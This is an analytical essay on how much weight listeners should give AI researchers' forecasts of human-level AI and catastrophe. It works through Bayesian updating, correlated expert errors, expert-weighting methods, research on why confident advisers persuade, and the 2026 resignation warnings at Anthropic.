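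Grace is right that decisions imply probabilities, but this doesn't make anybody's probability accurate. A government that needs to know whether the risk is 3% or 0.38% can't learn it from a survey, and it would also have to guess how much of the risk a policy would remove. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is sensible where such policies exist. Their argument doesn't show that the risk is small, though people sometimes use it that way. Without past cases, a theory or a track record, nobody can justify an estimate of 0.01% any better than one of 10%.

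### Researchers who want to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement says there is a "real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, but gives no probability. It also says the world may need the option to buy time.

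This was a petition, so it can't show what share of the companies' staff agree. It does show that concern extends well beyond a few people who have left, and the signatories were asking for something that could slow their own employers down. But the request was modest enough that someone who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary could have signed it as a precaution.

In a survey that autumn, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, Sandle (2026) reported on November 7 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. Because the result combines slowing with stopping, there may be no majority for either policy alone. Researchers may also want a slower pace because of jobs, cyberattacks or the concentration of power. Even among those worried about extinction, someone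 who puts its probability at 1% could favour a slowdown as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. The result is therefore much better evidence of what researchers want than of how likely they think extinction is.

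## How far a forecast should change a listener's belief

When an AI researcher says that human-level AI is coming soon, how far a listener should change their belief depends on how much more likely the researcher is to say this if it is true than if it is false. Such predictions have often failed, but a researcher who is wrong most of the time can still be worth listening to.

### Why a poor forecaster can be informative

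Suppose a listener gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and then asks a researcher about it. Researchers like this one would say "soon" with probability 0.6 if it will arrive by then, and with probability 0.3 if it won't. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability after new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

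A 20% chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so hearing "soon" doubles the odds to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

Counting gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, we'd expect:

| | AI arrives within ten years | It doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher says "soon" | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Researcher doesn't | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

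Of the 36 researchers who say "soon", 24 are wrong, but their forecasts still give a listener useful information. Their record is poor partly because the event is unlikely to begin with. If its probability were 60% instead of 20%, the same researchers, with the same habits, would be right three times in four when they said "soon".

Silence is evidence too. Of the 64 researchers who don't say "soon", 8 are in situations where AI is about to arrive, so the listener's probability should fall to 12.5%. The two possible updates average back to where the listener started:

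0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%

A listener who expects a conversation with a researcher to make them more convinced should already be more convinced. People who grow more confident whenever a researcher says "soon", but never less confident when a researcher doesn't, will drift towards certainty whatever the truth is.

The same reasoning applies to expressions of confidence. Suppose a researcher would say "I'm certain" with probability 0.3 if AI is coming soon and 0.1 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a listener who thought there was a 20% chance that AI is coming soon should raise it to 43%. The researcher's certainty is unjustified, since such statements would be wrong more often than right, but hearing it should still more than double the listener's probability.

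Lab insiders have reasons to name early dates whatever they see. If they say AI is coming soon 90% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and their forecast raises a listener's probability from 20% to 22%. An insider who declines to say "soon" is more informative. That happens 10% of the time if AI is coming soon and 20% of the time if it isn't, so it halves the odds and lowers the listener's probability from 20% to 11%. Real insiders may deserve a higher ratio because they also see results that outsiders haven't seen.

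### When a forecast should change nothing

A statement carries no information if the speaker was equally likely to make it whether or not it was true. AI Impacts noticed in 2015 that past predictions of human-level AI, apart from the very oldest, gave about the same range of waiting times as recent ones. That was weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to developments in AI. Researchers responded more clearly after ChatGPT, when they moved their dates for high-level machine intelligence much earlier.

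News coverage can make researchers' statements nearly uninformative. Suppose a journalist asks ten of the researchers in the first example, who answer independently, and writes a story if at least one says "soon". The journalist will almost certainly have a story if AI is coming soon, but will also have one 97% of the time if it isn't (1 − 0.7^10). A reader who sees only the headline should therefore raise their probability that AI is coming soon from 20% to about 20.5%. The reader would learn much more from knowing how many of the ten said "soon".

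A forecast should also have no effect on a listener who already has all of the speaker's evidence. If a researcher says "soon" only because of a METR report, a listener who has read and understood the report just as well has already taken it into account. Similarly, someone whose 20% estimate came from a survey of AI researchers shouldn't update again after hearing a respondent's forecast, because the survey already included it.

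A forecast is hardest to weigh when nobody can estimate the ratio of how often researchers say "soon" when it is true to how often they say it when it is false. Estimating that ratio takes past cases where the event was coming and past cases where it wasn't. Benchmark scores provide plenty of both, but for human-level AI there are only cases where it wasn't coming. About three in ten answers in Donald Michie's 1972 poll predicted human-level AI within twenty years. It didn't arrive, which suggests that researchers say "soon" roughly 30% of the time when it is false. But nobody has yet observed what they say shortly before human-level AI arrives. If most of them are like Wilbur Wright, who thought flight was fifty years away two years before it happened, they may say "soon" no more often than they did in 1972.

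Uncertainty about the ratio usually calls for a smaller update. Suppose a listener starts at 20% and thinks the researcher is equally likely to be informative, saying "soon" with probability 0.6 if that is true and 0.3 if it is false, or to say "soon" half the time regardless. Averaging gives 0.55 and 0.40, a ratio of about 1.4, which raises the listener's probability to 26% instead of 33%. A listener who can't tell whether the ratio is nearer to 0.8 or to 3 could end up anywhere from 17% to 43%.

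*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends alternatives to a single probability for this kind of ignorance. "Belief" counts only what the evidence definitely supports, and "plausibility" counts everything it doesn't rule out. In the brief's example, one side of a die is known to be a star, two sides are known not to be, and the other three are unknown. The belief that a roll will show a star is therefore 1/6, and the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers shows how much we don't know. Reporting both is more honest than making up a likelihood ratio, though someone who has to make a decision will still have to choose a number in that range.

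### Why thousands of respondents are not thousands of witnesses

A listener who treated each researcher's opinion as independent evidence would become certain very quickly. If each opinion had a likelihood ratio of 2, ten researchers who all said "soon" would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the listener's belief from 20% to 99.6%. If 60% of researchers would say "soon" when it is true and 30% when it is false, and 2,778 respondents answered independently, the share saying "soon" would be within about two points of either 60% or 30%, so the survey would settle the question.

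Real surveys can't reveal the future like this, because researchers read the same papers, use the same models and talk to one another, and so they are often wrong together. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows with Bayes' rule when a second opinion adds anything. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, the combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X multiplied by

P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes the claim and it is false)

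If Y believes whatever X does, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X's claim is true or false, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to agree with true and false claims. Y's opinion counts as further evidence only if Y had some chance of noticing that X was wrong, for example by doing a separate experiment or checking X's reasoning for errors.

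In the earlier example, hearing "soon" from one researcher raised the listener's belief from 20% to 33%. Hearing the same from a second, fully independent researcher would raise that belief to 50%. If the second researcher would instead agree with the first 80% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the belief would rise only to 40%.

A similar calculation works for surveys that ask for dates. Suppose each forecast has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two forecasters have an average correlation of r. The variance of the average of n forecasts is then

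(1/n²) × [nv + n(n − 1)rv] = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent forecasters who would be as accurate as the n correlated ones:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

For the 2,778 researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023, a correlation of 0.2 gives

2,778 / (1 + 2,777 × 0.2) ≈ 5

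| Average correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 2,778 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors is r, a survey can't be more accurate than one of 1/r independent respondents, however many people take part. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five independent respondents, and the first ten actual respondents provide most of the accuracy that thousands would.

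The 0.2 is an assumption, because nobody can measure the correlation between forecasters' errors before HLMI arrives. We can think of each error as having a personal part and a part that everyone shares, with the correlation, r, being the shared part's fraction of the variance. The spread of the answers can't be used to estimate r because it reflects only the personal part. As AI Impacts points out, forecasts that differ by decades can't all be right, but their average may still be quite informative. Averaging cancels out the personal errors but not the shared one. If a typical forecaster is wrong by 20 years, the average of 2,778 forecasts would typically be wrong by less than five months if their errors were independent, but by about nine years if the correlation were 0.2.

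Forecasts with known results provide some evidence about r. Researchers who studied older panels of experts in other fields found few with strongly correlated errors, which suggests that r is low. AI forecasts suggest that it is higher, since most of those made since 2021 have been wrong in the same direction. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human forecasters and the best AI forecasting systems have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. Adding AI systems to a panel may therefore add little independent evidence.

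Different methods can also share errors. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier AGI dates is a stronger signal because it appears in three methods they call independent: expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But traders in prediction markets can read the surveys and the models, and the surveyed experts, traders and modellers all saw the release of ChatGPT. Their agreement is some evidence for earlier dates, but probably much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

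### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

If a survey contains only a handful of independent opinions, it matters more which respondents a listener trusts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method called the classical model for deciding this. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes how experts answer both the questions the organisers care about and test questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions or will learn them soon, while the experts don't. The test questions can't be trivia, because experts are no better than other people at guessing the population of Venice, and how well they guess doesn't predict how well they will do on questions in their own field.

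For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. With ten test questions, about one answer should fall outside the expert's range. Suppose that three do. The chance that a well-calibrated expert would be unlucky enough to miss three or more is

1 − 0.9^10 − (10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9) − (45 × 0.1² × 0.9^8) ≈ 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 = 0.07

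and this is the expert's score. Four misses would give 0.01, and five would give 0.002.

The full version also checks whether the answers fall evenly above and below the middle values. It sorts them into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers, and compares these expected shares (p) with the actual shares (s):

D = 2 × number of questions × Σ s ln(s/p)

The score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large. Analysts approximate it using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with one answer below the range, four in each middle interval and one above has a D of 0.89 and a score of 0.83. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that this is the highest possible score with ten questions.

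Experts also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, but experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Very narrow ranges don't make up for poor accuracy, because accuracy scores differ between experts by factors of thousands, while information scores differ by a factor of about three.

One study used the method to estimate the damage that invasive species arriving by ship had done to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered thirteen test questions about figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the year's commercial fish catch. The best expert scored 0.45, seven scored below 0.001, and only two received any weight. Weighting all nine equally gave similar damage estimates, but the ranges were 34% wider on average.

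Experts often do this badly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and found that about three quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. They also tested whether the differences between experts were luck, by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, only two or three of the 49 real panels should have had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions. Twenty did, so some experts are better than others at judging what they don't know.

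Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from about 80% of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting on the combined score in 42 of the 49 studies, but the advantage came from narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, the weighted panels did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weighting.

Weighting experts by performance also matters less than asking them how uncertain they are. A simple average of the experts' middle values had errors 1.46 times as large as an equal-weight combination of their full ranges, and 1.65 times as large as a performance-weighted combination of those ranges. Weighting the ranges therefore reduced the error by only about another 12%. ESPAI already averages respondents' probability curves rather than their dates, so it should have much of the benefit of using full ranges without any test questions.

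Critics of the method doubt that performance on the test questions predicts performance on the main ones. Organisers can rarely check, because they consult experts when data are missing. Researchers later learned the true answers to the main questions in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006, and in none of the 33 later studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. Ten test questions are also fewer than the fifteen or more that Hanea and Nane recommend. They describe two experts who gave identical ranges but scored 0.39 and 0.83. The lower-scoring expert's middle values were exactly right on four questions, but the method counts an exact hit as falling on one side of the middle, which made that expert's estimates look lopsided.

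AI timelines may be a poor subject for the method. For Colson and Cooke, the ideal question is one that people could answer by measurement in principle but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. They think it would be pointless to ask experts about the behaviour of a god, and they warn that nobody may be expert at predicting outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. The arrival of HLMI depends on investment and regulation as well as technical progress.

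### Attempts to test AI experts

Nobody seems to have published a study that uses Cooke's method to weight AI researchers' timelines. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes performance weighting as standard in high-stakes fields, and nuclear regulators have used it for decades, but studies of AI have used only parts of the approach.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Delphi study of 272 experts, chose them for their experience or publications, not for how well they answered questions with known answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises and has superforecasters question their reasoning. In a related study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers measured how closely each expert agreed with the consensus, and acknowledged that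 all of the experts might be far from the truth. Checking the answers still uncovered some mistakes, such as when one expert was asked how much AI would increase a quantity and gave a number that was a third of the starting value.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, came closer to scoring people who forecast AI. They asked 67 experts, including AI researchers and professional forecasters, about the prospects for computers with subjective experience. The experts also predicted how others in their own specialty would answer two of the questions, and these predictions could be checked against the actual answers. Caviola and Saad then tested whether the experts who predicted their peers well had different views about the future. Four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, but chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after a correction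 for the number of tests. They also note that someone may predict their peers well simply by guessing who else was in the survey.

LEAP's questions about benchmark results are suitable for testing AI forecasters. But weighting forecasters by their accuracy on these questions might hardly change the forecast for HLMI, because people in the AI Digest survey who expected HLMI early were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected it late. The test would also take much more of researchers' time than ESPAI does. Cooke and colleagues advise interviewing experts or supervising them while they answer, and discourage sending questionnaires to large numbers of people in the hope that enough will reply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, lists the cost of such procedures and the scarcity of experts among the obstacles, and calls calibration against known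 answers a key unresolved challenge.

### Goldman's tests

Without scores, a listener has to judge experts by other signs. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between experts who disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials and what other experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople often can't judge an expert's arguments directly because the premises are technical. But they may notice that one side answers every objection while the other doesn't, which is some sign of who knows more. In LEAP's forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems, for example, most pessimists ignored or dismissed Google DeepMind's hint of a coming solution, and the optimists turned out to be nearer the truth. However, we know this only in hindsight, and when sceptics and worried experts debated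 extinction for eight weeks, they answered each other at length without settling anything. Goldman also warns against relying on how quickly and smoothly someone replies, since a good debater can do that without knowing much.

Counting the experts on each side can mislead because experts may share the same errors. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have nearly the same median dates for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but both groups follow the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another, so creationists wouldn't become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary biologists.

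Credentials also reflect agreement, because institutions give them to people who have mastered what the institution considers fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do AI research, but not that they can predict when AI will take over other people's jobs. A high reputation doesn't show that someone judges uncertainty well, either. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched their experience and publications but not their performance on test questions. Quoting the most famous researcher available is therefore a poor way to get an accurate forecast.

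Interests are easier for outsiders to discover. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Companies may have sponsored better drugs, but a favourable result from a company-funded study is still weaker evidence than the same result from an independent one. An unfavourable result from a company-funded study is stronger evidence. By the same logic, when lab employees ask for ways to slow down their own industry, their concern deserves more weight than a similar statement from someone whose career depends on warning about AI. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for outsiders to detect. Researchers competing for funding may all exaggerate how promising their results are, and comparing them with one another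 would not reveal it.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, and that laypeople can use them because some claims that only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Many forecasts of AI capabilities can already be checked in this way. Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and extinction cannot yet be checked, so laypeople lack the most useful test for the forecasts they most need help judging.

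Each group of AI forecasters does well on some of these tests and badly on others. Lab insiders have unreleased results and large financial interests. Academic researchers have fewer such interests, but less access to unreleased results and little practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have track records, mostly on other subjects, and in 2022 they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says that there are no experts who can tell us when AGI will arrive, "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

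### Deferring to experts or weighing their reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether a layperson should try to judge experts. John Hardwig argued that laypeople's reliance on experts is necessarily blind, because they lack the expert's reasons. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held that people may believe what others tell them by default, without checking that the speaker is reliable. Goldman replies that a default rule doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, since nobody can believe both. He also thinks that trust needn't be blind, because a listener who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think they are good.

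In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues against deferring to experts, on the grounds that their judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true than novices' and that they have much the same cognitive biases. Forecasts of AI capabilities are evidence against the first claim, because researchers have underestimated progress by less than the public has. Experts can also share novices' biases and still know far more. Mizrahi's argument is stronger for social effects and catastrophe, where AI researchers haven't shown that they predict better than other people.

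The opposite policy is to ignore who is speaking and assess the question oneself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this "extremely unpromising", because experts' training gives them a large advantage, and Goldman agrees. But a forecast about AI usually combines several claims, and a layperson can judge some of them. Suppose a researcher expects machines to do all office work by 2030 because the length of the software tasks they can complete is doubling every four months. Anyone can look up the trend. It makes sense to defer to researchers on the technical question of whether current methods can sustain it, at least where they agree for independent reasons. But an experienced accountant or lawyer may know more than the researcher about whether success at software tasks will carry over to their field, since that depends partly on what the job involves.

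A listener who weighs a researcher's reasons should avoid counting them twice. Before the listener hears the argument, the researcher's confidence is evidence that good reasons exist. Once the listener has understood the argument and adjusted for the trend, that confidence is evidence only of whatever else the researcher knows, such as unpublished results or experience judging which methods will keep working. If the researcher knows nothing else relevant, the listener should assign the same probability whether the researcher giving the argument is very confident or hesitant.

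## Why confident forecasters persuade people

A researcher's confidence can be a good reason to take a forecast more seriously, but few listeners work out how much more. In psychology experiments, people usually trust confident advisers more until they see those advisers make mistakes, and it may take decades to find out that a forecast about AI timelines was wrong.

### A preference for overconfident advisers

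In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other always predicted the same direction as the first, but with more confidence, giving 80%, for example, when the first gave 65%. Both therefore got the direction right for 18 of 24 stocks.

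In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds preferred to hire that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). The students also thought the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone concluded that people use a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that whoever sounds surer knows more.

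Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out another possible reason. Suppose the calibrated adviser is 75% sure of every call and the overconfident one is 90% sure. On the 18 stocks where both are right, the overconfident adviser's probability is closer to the outcome. But overconfidence costs more on the other six, so the overconfident adviser has the worse Brier score:

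- Calibrated: (18 × 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 24 ≈ 0.19
- Overconfident: (18 × 0.10² + 6 × 0.90²) / 24 = 0.21

Someone who only counts how often each adviser came closer will choose the overconfident one, 18 to 6. The students also apparently had no money at stake, so they had little reason to count more carefully.

### Competing for customers

Advisers who have to sell their advice learn to sound sure. Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) reports three studies of people selling advice. The sellers were overconfident even without competition, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competing for customers made them more overconfident, including when some advisers were better than others.

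Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a 2009 *New Scientist* article, describes one of Moore's experiments. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess. More confident advisers sold more, and the advice grew more precise over the rounds. Precision did not increase this way when buyers could only accept or refuse a single adviser. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence influenced them more.

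The buyers had some reason to trust precise advice because, as Moore pointed out, people tend to give narrower ranges on subjects they know well, so precision is often a sign of knowledge. Competition makes that sign less reliable, because an adviser who knows little has as much reason to sound precise as one who knows a lot. AI companies compete for investors and staff, and forecasters compete for readers, so precision could become a less reliable sign of knowledge in AI timelines too. But Moore's volunteers were guessing weights, and AI researchers also have scientific reputations to protect.

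### When listeners see the mistakes

Confidence can backfire when people learn the speaker was wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues showed this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. They believed a witness who was absolutely sure more than one who admitted some doubt. But in half of the versions, the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when a thief had left a room, and students then found the confident witness less credible than the doubtful one.

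This experiment was small, with only about 12 students per version, but another with 103 people had a similar result. In the second, two witnesses disagreed about a car accident, and participants initially believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident one more credible.

Price and Stone's students had also seen their adviser make mistakes, but still preferred confidence. Sah and colleagues suspected that this preference depends partly on how easily people can check an adviser. Their participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, heard from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their estimates. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average,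 and hesitant ones 30%. Some advisers were right about all five photographs and others were wrong about all five.

In a study of 377 people, some learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never learned, and some could give up a lottery ticket to find out. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's figure, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it.

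| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Costs one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Unavailable | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant. When people could see for free how accurate their adviser was, they moved 0.82 of the way towards accurate advisers and 0.53 towards inaccurate ones. Confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest credibility ratings. When people couldn't check an adviser's accuracy, they relied on the adviser's confidence.

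Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of those with a hesitant adviser, 53% paid for information at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Refusing to pay was often sensible, because the information cost one ticket, half of the most anyone could win on a photograph. But the price was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. People who never paid moved about twice as far towards confident advisers as towards hesitant ones (0.83 and 0.42), while those who paid moved about equally far towards both.

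### Sounding sure about uncertain things

Advisers don't have to claim certainty to be persuasive. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants preferred confident advisers to ones who said they were "not sure", but they didn't think less of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range, or who called one outcome "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked hearing "probably" from an adviser who seemed confident.

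*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested whether people also act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sport, and could win small sums for accuracy. They then saw a prediction that usually came from a statistical model. For one set of American football games, some participants saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in total. Others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

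In the sports studies, adding a range made people about three percentage points more likely to use the advice instead of their own prediction. The effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten studies, but it contradicts the common belief that advisers lose influence by admitting uncertainty. The effect was about the same when the advice was random, so a range makes advice slightly more persuasive whether or not the advice is good.

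An AI researcher could therefore probably say "a 50% chance by 2040, but anywhere from 2030 to 2070 is plausible" without losing the audience. But people might not accept a forty-year range as readily as a thirty-point range for a game they can watch that weekend.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers also seemed more expert if their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Looking for this variation is sensible, since a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones won't be equally sure about all of them.

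### Why track records seldom correct timelines

Participants in the weight experiment could learn within minutes whether their adviser was any good. Someone who makes one twenty-year forecast at a time gets only two results in a forty-year career. Sah and colleagues say the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are hard to assess because they are vague, depend on many conditions and take too long to come true. Many AI timelines are hard to assess for the same three reasons.

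Definitions can also change before the date arrives. Someone who predicted artificial general intelligence by 2030 may say in 2031 that it has arrived, and critics may sincerely disagree because they define the term differently. Even short-term forecasts can have this problem. Amodei never said whose code he meant, so his supporters and his critics can both cite his 90% prediction.

Few listeners will check a forecast, because they would have to find the exact words, work out what they meant and look up what happened. Tetlock could score political experts because he had collected their predictions as numbers in advance. Most public statements about AI are not in that form. AI Forecast Ledger, which tries to grade the boldest ones, had settled only five by September 2026. If people behave as they did in the weight experiment, they are least likely to check the forecasters who sound most confident.

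People can also show confidence without saying anything that could turn out false. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2018) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed nonverbally. Meikle explains in Mendoza College of Business' *When overconfidence Is an asset, and when it's a liability* (2018) that candidates who expressed overconfidence nonverbally remained the most trusted choice even after people learned that they had been overconfident. A researcher whose manner seems sure in a television interview may likewise remain trusted after the forecast has failed.

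### Which researchers get heard

Journalists need something definite to report. Croxton's headline about superintelligence arriving "as soon as next year" is hedged, but it gives only the early end of the experts' range, and readers will remember "next year." A best guess of 2047, give or take a few decades, is harder to fit into a headline.

Audiences seem to reward confidence too. Isegoria's *When Confidence Trumps Competence* describes a study that tracked how many followers pundits gained. Accurate predictions brought slightly more followers, but confidence had nearly three times the effect. The study wasn't about AI researchers, whose audience may include more people who can notice mistakes.

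Fame also makes forecasters more persuasive, and they can keep it after a bad forecast. Ten years after Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, newspapers were still writing about his mistake, but their headlines still called him the "Godfather of AI". He earned that title for his work on neural networks, which doesn't show that he can predict what hospitals will do.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

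A less famous researcher can get attention by giving something up. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced it in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published in Fortune.

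Several researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported some of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, in his reply to Coxon, gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that senior employees are the most concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

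Statements like these are costly because they can lose the speaker money, friends or a job. People rarely pay such a price for something they don't believe, so the cost is good evidence of sincerity. But sincere people can be wrong. Suppose a researcher would come to believe that AI is very dangerous with probability 0.6 if it is, and 0.4 if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) If warnings cost nothing and attract attention, perhaps half of the researchers who don't believe in the danger will warn about it anyway. The probability of a warning is then

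- 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if AI is very dangerous
- 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 if it isn't

This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which would raise a listener's belief from 20% to 22%. If giving a warning requires so much sacrifice that only believers do it, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the listener's belief rises to 27%. In this example, a greater sacrifice couldn't raise it further, because the listener is already sure that the researcher means it.

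It's hard to say how much Coxon gave up by resigning. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so leaving then was expensive. But employees who resign may keep shares they already own, and a famous resignation can lead to other work. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they probably gave up less. Anthropic has also long presented itself as the company most worried about safety, which makes it easier for its staff to say that AI is dangerous. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan is more embarrassing for Anthropic than his general warning, so it is better evidence.

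Some critics think that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and attracting investment. If so, insiders would lose little by giving such warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the talk causes the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rush to build more AI then made people worry.

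The three statements are best as evidence of what people inside Anthropic believe. Coxon had left and the other two had stayed, so they had different incentives, yet all three described colleagues who take the danger seriously. The statements are weaker evidence that the danger is real, since the three worked at the same company and probably saw many of the same results. The public also sees sacrifices from only one side. Employees who think the risk is serious can show it by giving up a well-paid job, but those who think it is negligible can't show it by staying, since people may stay whatever they believe.

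News coverage can also make insiders sound more typical than they are. Hubinger puts the chance of everyone dying within a decade above 10%, which Nolan describes as close to the median answer to AI Impacts' 2022 question about losing control of AI. But that question had no deadline and also covered outcomes other than extinction, so Hubinger is probably much more worried than the typical respondent.

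### What warnings do to public opinion

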